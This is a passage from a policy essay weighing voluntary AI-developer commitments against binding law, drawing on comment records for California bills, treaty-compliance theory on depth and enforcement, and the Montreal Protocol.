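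American federal agencies routinely publish the comments they receive on proposed regulations and must respond to the significant ones. The public letters on California's SB 1047 also left a much clearer record of companies' influence than the drafting of the EU code did.

Comments are most useful when they propose exact wording. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a response to a draft report on AI policy for California, suggested protecting employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The law that followed, SB 53, protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger". But the phrase comes from older whistleblower laws, as Bullock and Arnold noted, and the bill's author could have found it there. Even a complete record of comments often won't show whether they influenced a law.

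Helping to draft a commitment may itself make people somewhat more willing to comply with it. The Living Library's *Do Open Comment Processes Increase Regulatory Compliance?* summarises a laboratory experiment in which an open comment process reduced rule-breaking and increased contributions to a shared fund. But compliance decayed faster among people who could comment, so the benefit may not last. The participants were also individuals playing a game, and being consulted is unlikely to make a company's lawyers feel bound.

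A company that wants to avoid attention can request changes through a trade association or by telephone. Publication rules would need to cover meetings and late drafts as well as letters, and require associations to name the members who asked for a change. Companies would still need a way to submit trade secrets privately, because without one they would have a good excuse for saying nothing useful in public.

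### Participation and depth

The main objection to all of these designs is that a text every developer will sign may be too weak to matter. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes the classic version of this argument about treaties. It argues that countries mostly choose treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. The paper was a reply to scholars who had noticed that countries usually keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement is not very important.

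They compare this to a school official who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds few, and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary. But the orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, who is easier to play, so the count is misleading unless she also considers how hard the music is.

For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100% to show why depth needs enforcement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. To sustain a cut of 5%, each country must be ready to punish cheating for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a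 cut of more than about 37%.

AI developers have so far faced little punishment for breaking or weakening their promises, so this model predicts that the texts they sign will be shallow. The Seoul commitments, under which each company set its own limits, fit that prediction. Similarly, Bullock and Arnold warn that a whistleblower law that protects only employees who report breaches of company policy gives the company a reason to keep its policies weak.

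The number of signatures therefore needs to be multiplied by how much each signer reduces risk beyond what it would have done anyway. Suppose ten companies sign a text that produces an extra reduction of 1 unit each, while four sign a stricter text that produces 4 units each. The stricter text reduces risk by 16 units in total and the popular one by 10. If the popular text only describes what all ten were already doing, it achieves nothing. It is difficult to know what a company would have done without signing, and Downs and colleagues admit that their suggestions for estimating this, such as using the position on the day of signing, are crude.

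The objection applies much more to some of the nine designs than to others. Signing by chapter and published reservations increase participation by letting companies do less. A safe harbour does not change what companies must do, and if a company loses its protection when it cheats, that loss provides some of the punishment that a more demanding text needs. The same is true of contracts that a government can cancel. An activation threshold can also support a more demanding text, because companies will accept more when their rivals must do it too.

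A shallow agreement can also be strengthened later. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required only a 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying gases, and governments tightened it to a complete phase-out within a few years. The White House accord gained deadlines after about nine weeks. But trade restrictions backed the protocol, and chemical companies were developing substitutes that they wanted to sell. Nothing yet suggests that the accord will be tightened in the same way, and companies that expect it to be might refuse to sign.

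### The case for binding law instead

Some critics think the effort to attract signatures is misplaced. A coalition of groups that opposed SB 813, including Tech Equity and the Children's Advocacy Institute, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the best option was simply to require that AI developers "be regulated just like other products". The committee's analysis added that certification with immunity sets a maximum for safety, because a developer has no legal reason to do more than the certifier asks, whereas SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a minimum.

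A law has advantages over a pledge. It binds every developer it covers, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one, and companies can obey it together without risking an antitrust suit. Nobody has to design incentives for signing. A law can also increase the number of outside audits, which is an advantage if they are valuable. Illinois, which requires them, will get more than California, whose new framework left them voluntary.

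But companies also help to write laws, and they have more reason to shape a law than a voluntary commitment. In the worked example, the text had a 50% chance of mattering, so helping to draft it gained the company 50% × 8 − 1 = 3. If the text is certain to become law, the gain is 8 − 1 = 7, and the company would spend up to 8 on lobbying instead of 4. Winshell describes lobbying of this kind over California's SB 53.

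However, the company can't opt out of a law the way it can decline to sign a pledge it has weakened. If it spends 4 on lobbying and gets half of the law's requirements removed, it still has to obey the other half. Legislatures are slow, and neither Congress nor the White House seems close to agreeing on a federal safety law, so the United States will probably keep relying on voluntary texts for some time.

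The two approaches also work together, as in the EU. A pledge with no law behind it has to offer companies some other benefit, and governments have few that companies would value as much as a simpler way to comply with a law they can't avoid.
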